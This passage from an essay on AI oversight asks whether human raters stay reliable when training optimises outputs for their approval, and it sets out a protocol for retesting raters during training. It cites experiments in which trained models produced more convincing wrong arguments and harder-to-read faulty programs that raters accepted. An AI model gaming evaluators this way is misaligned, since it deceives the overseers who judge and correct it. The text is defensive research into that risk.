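Wei Dai raised a further difficulty with the example of asking whether a particular computer program ever stops. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs are relevant to that question, so Bob could overrule every useful answer and stay within his allowance. Questions about the bank program are likewise far less than 1% of the questions people normally meet, so Alice could lose even if she is right and people would have answered every question about it correctly.

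Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single number was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing someone manipulating them, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. So an ε measured on ordinary questions in calm conditions could be wrong for the same questions if a persuasive system presents them.

### Does understanding hold up better?

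When outputs are optimised for approval, a rater who understands an output has the advantage of being able to check the work itself. Training can easily produce careful error reports alongside unsound programs, so a careful report may no longer be a good sign that a program is sound. But if a program drops accounts with a zero balance, an engineer who traces such an account through it will find that it disappears, however well the program is written otherwise.

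One of Liu and colleagues' stories offers weak support for this. When people explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while those who relied on something else were right in 4 of 16. But in an easier story, people who cited physical evidence did no better than the rest. Nobody assigned people a way of reasoning, so the more careful readers may simply have noticed the physical clues.

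Feeling that they understand an output gives raters no such protection, because training the model can produce that feeling. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and raters noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their flaws less obvious, and more raters approved them with complete confidence. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. In both cases, raters could sincerely report that they had checked and understood the output. Recchia and colleagues found that looking things up may not help either.

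The understanding standard therefore works only if testers make raters demonstrate their understanding of outputs from the trained system. Even then, it has the drawback that raters must reject arguments that are true but obfuscated.

A test of how well raters understand an output is more informative if developers keep its scores out of the system's reward. If the reward depends on how well raters can explain an output, training will favour outputs that are easy to explain, including wrong ones with a simple and convincing explanation.

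Failures of calibrated reliability are harder to notice than failures of understanding. A rater who relies on a cue can't tell when training has made it useless, and the rater's old accuracy record still looks excellent. A new record will reveal the failure even if nobody can explain it, so both standards depend on retesting raters.

### Testing raters again during training

Wen and colleagues' comparison is a good model for such a test, whatever the flaws in their training. A developer could run it as follows:

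1. Take a random sample of outputs from the current version of the system, and a second sample of those with the highest rewards, where the raters' mistakes are likely to be most common.
2. Establish the correct verdicts afresh, with more time and stronger checks than the raters have. An old answer key can't cover mistakes that the system has only just begun to make.
3. Mix in outputs from before training, without telling the raters which are which.
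4. Compare the change in approval with the change in correctness, and work out what share of bad outputs the raters now accept and how confident they are about them.
5. If approval has risen much more than correctness, stop training on these ratings. Go back to the last version that raters judged well, then retrain the raters or change the reward.

The experts in the second step can be misled too. Wen and colleagues warn that this can happen to a developer who spot-checks a few outputs, which is another reason to run programs as well as read them.

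The developer needs enough bad outputs to detect a change in how often raters accept them. Wen and colleagues found that the share of bad programs accepted rose from about 30% to 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like that, the developer would need about 110 bad outputs from each version. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 435 from each. If only one output in ten is bad, experts would have to check ten times as many outputs to find them.

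Testing raters' error rate only at the end of training may be too late. In Wang's runs with the larger model, which lasted at least 150 steps, every judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% within 45 steps. The weakest judge reached that point within 17. Human raters' verdicts usually reach the system through a reward model, so the pace will be different, but a developer can test often at first and then less often if the raters' error rate stays steady.

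The more versions of a system a developer tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. Suppose a developer tests raters on 20 versions, all too misleading for the raters to judge, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer releases the version with the best result, that version may well have passed by luck, so it needs another test on new outputs before anyone relies on it.
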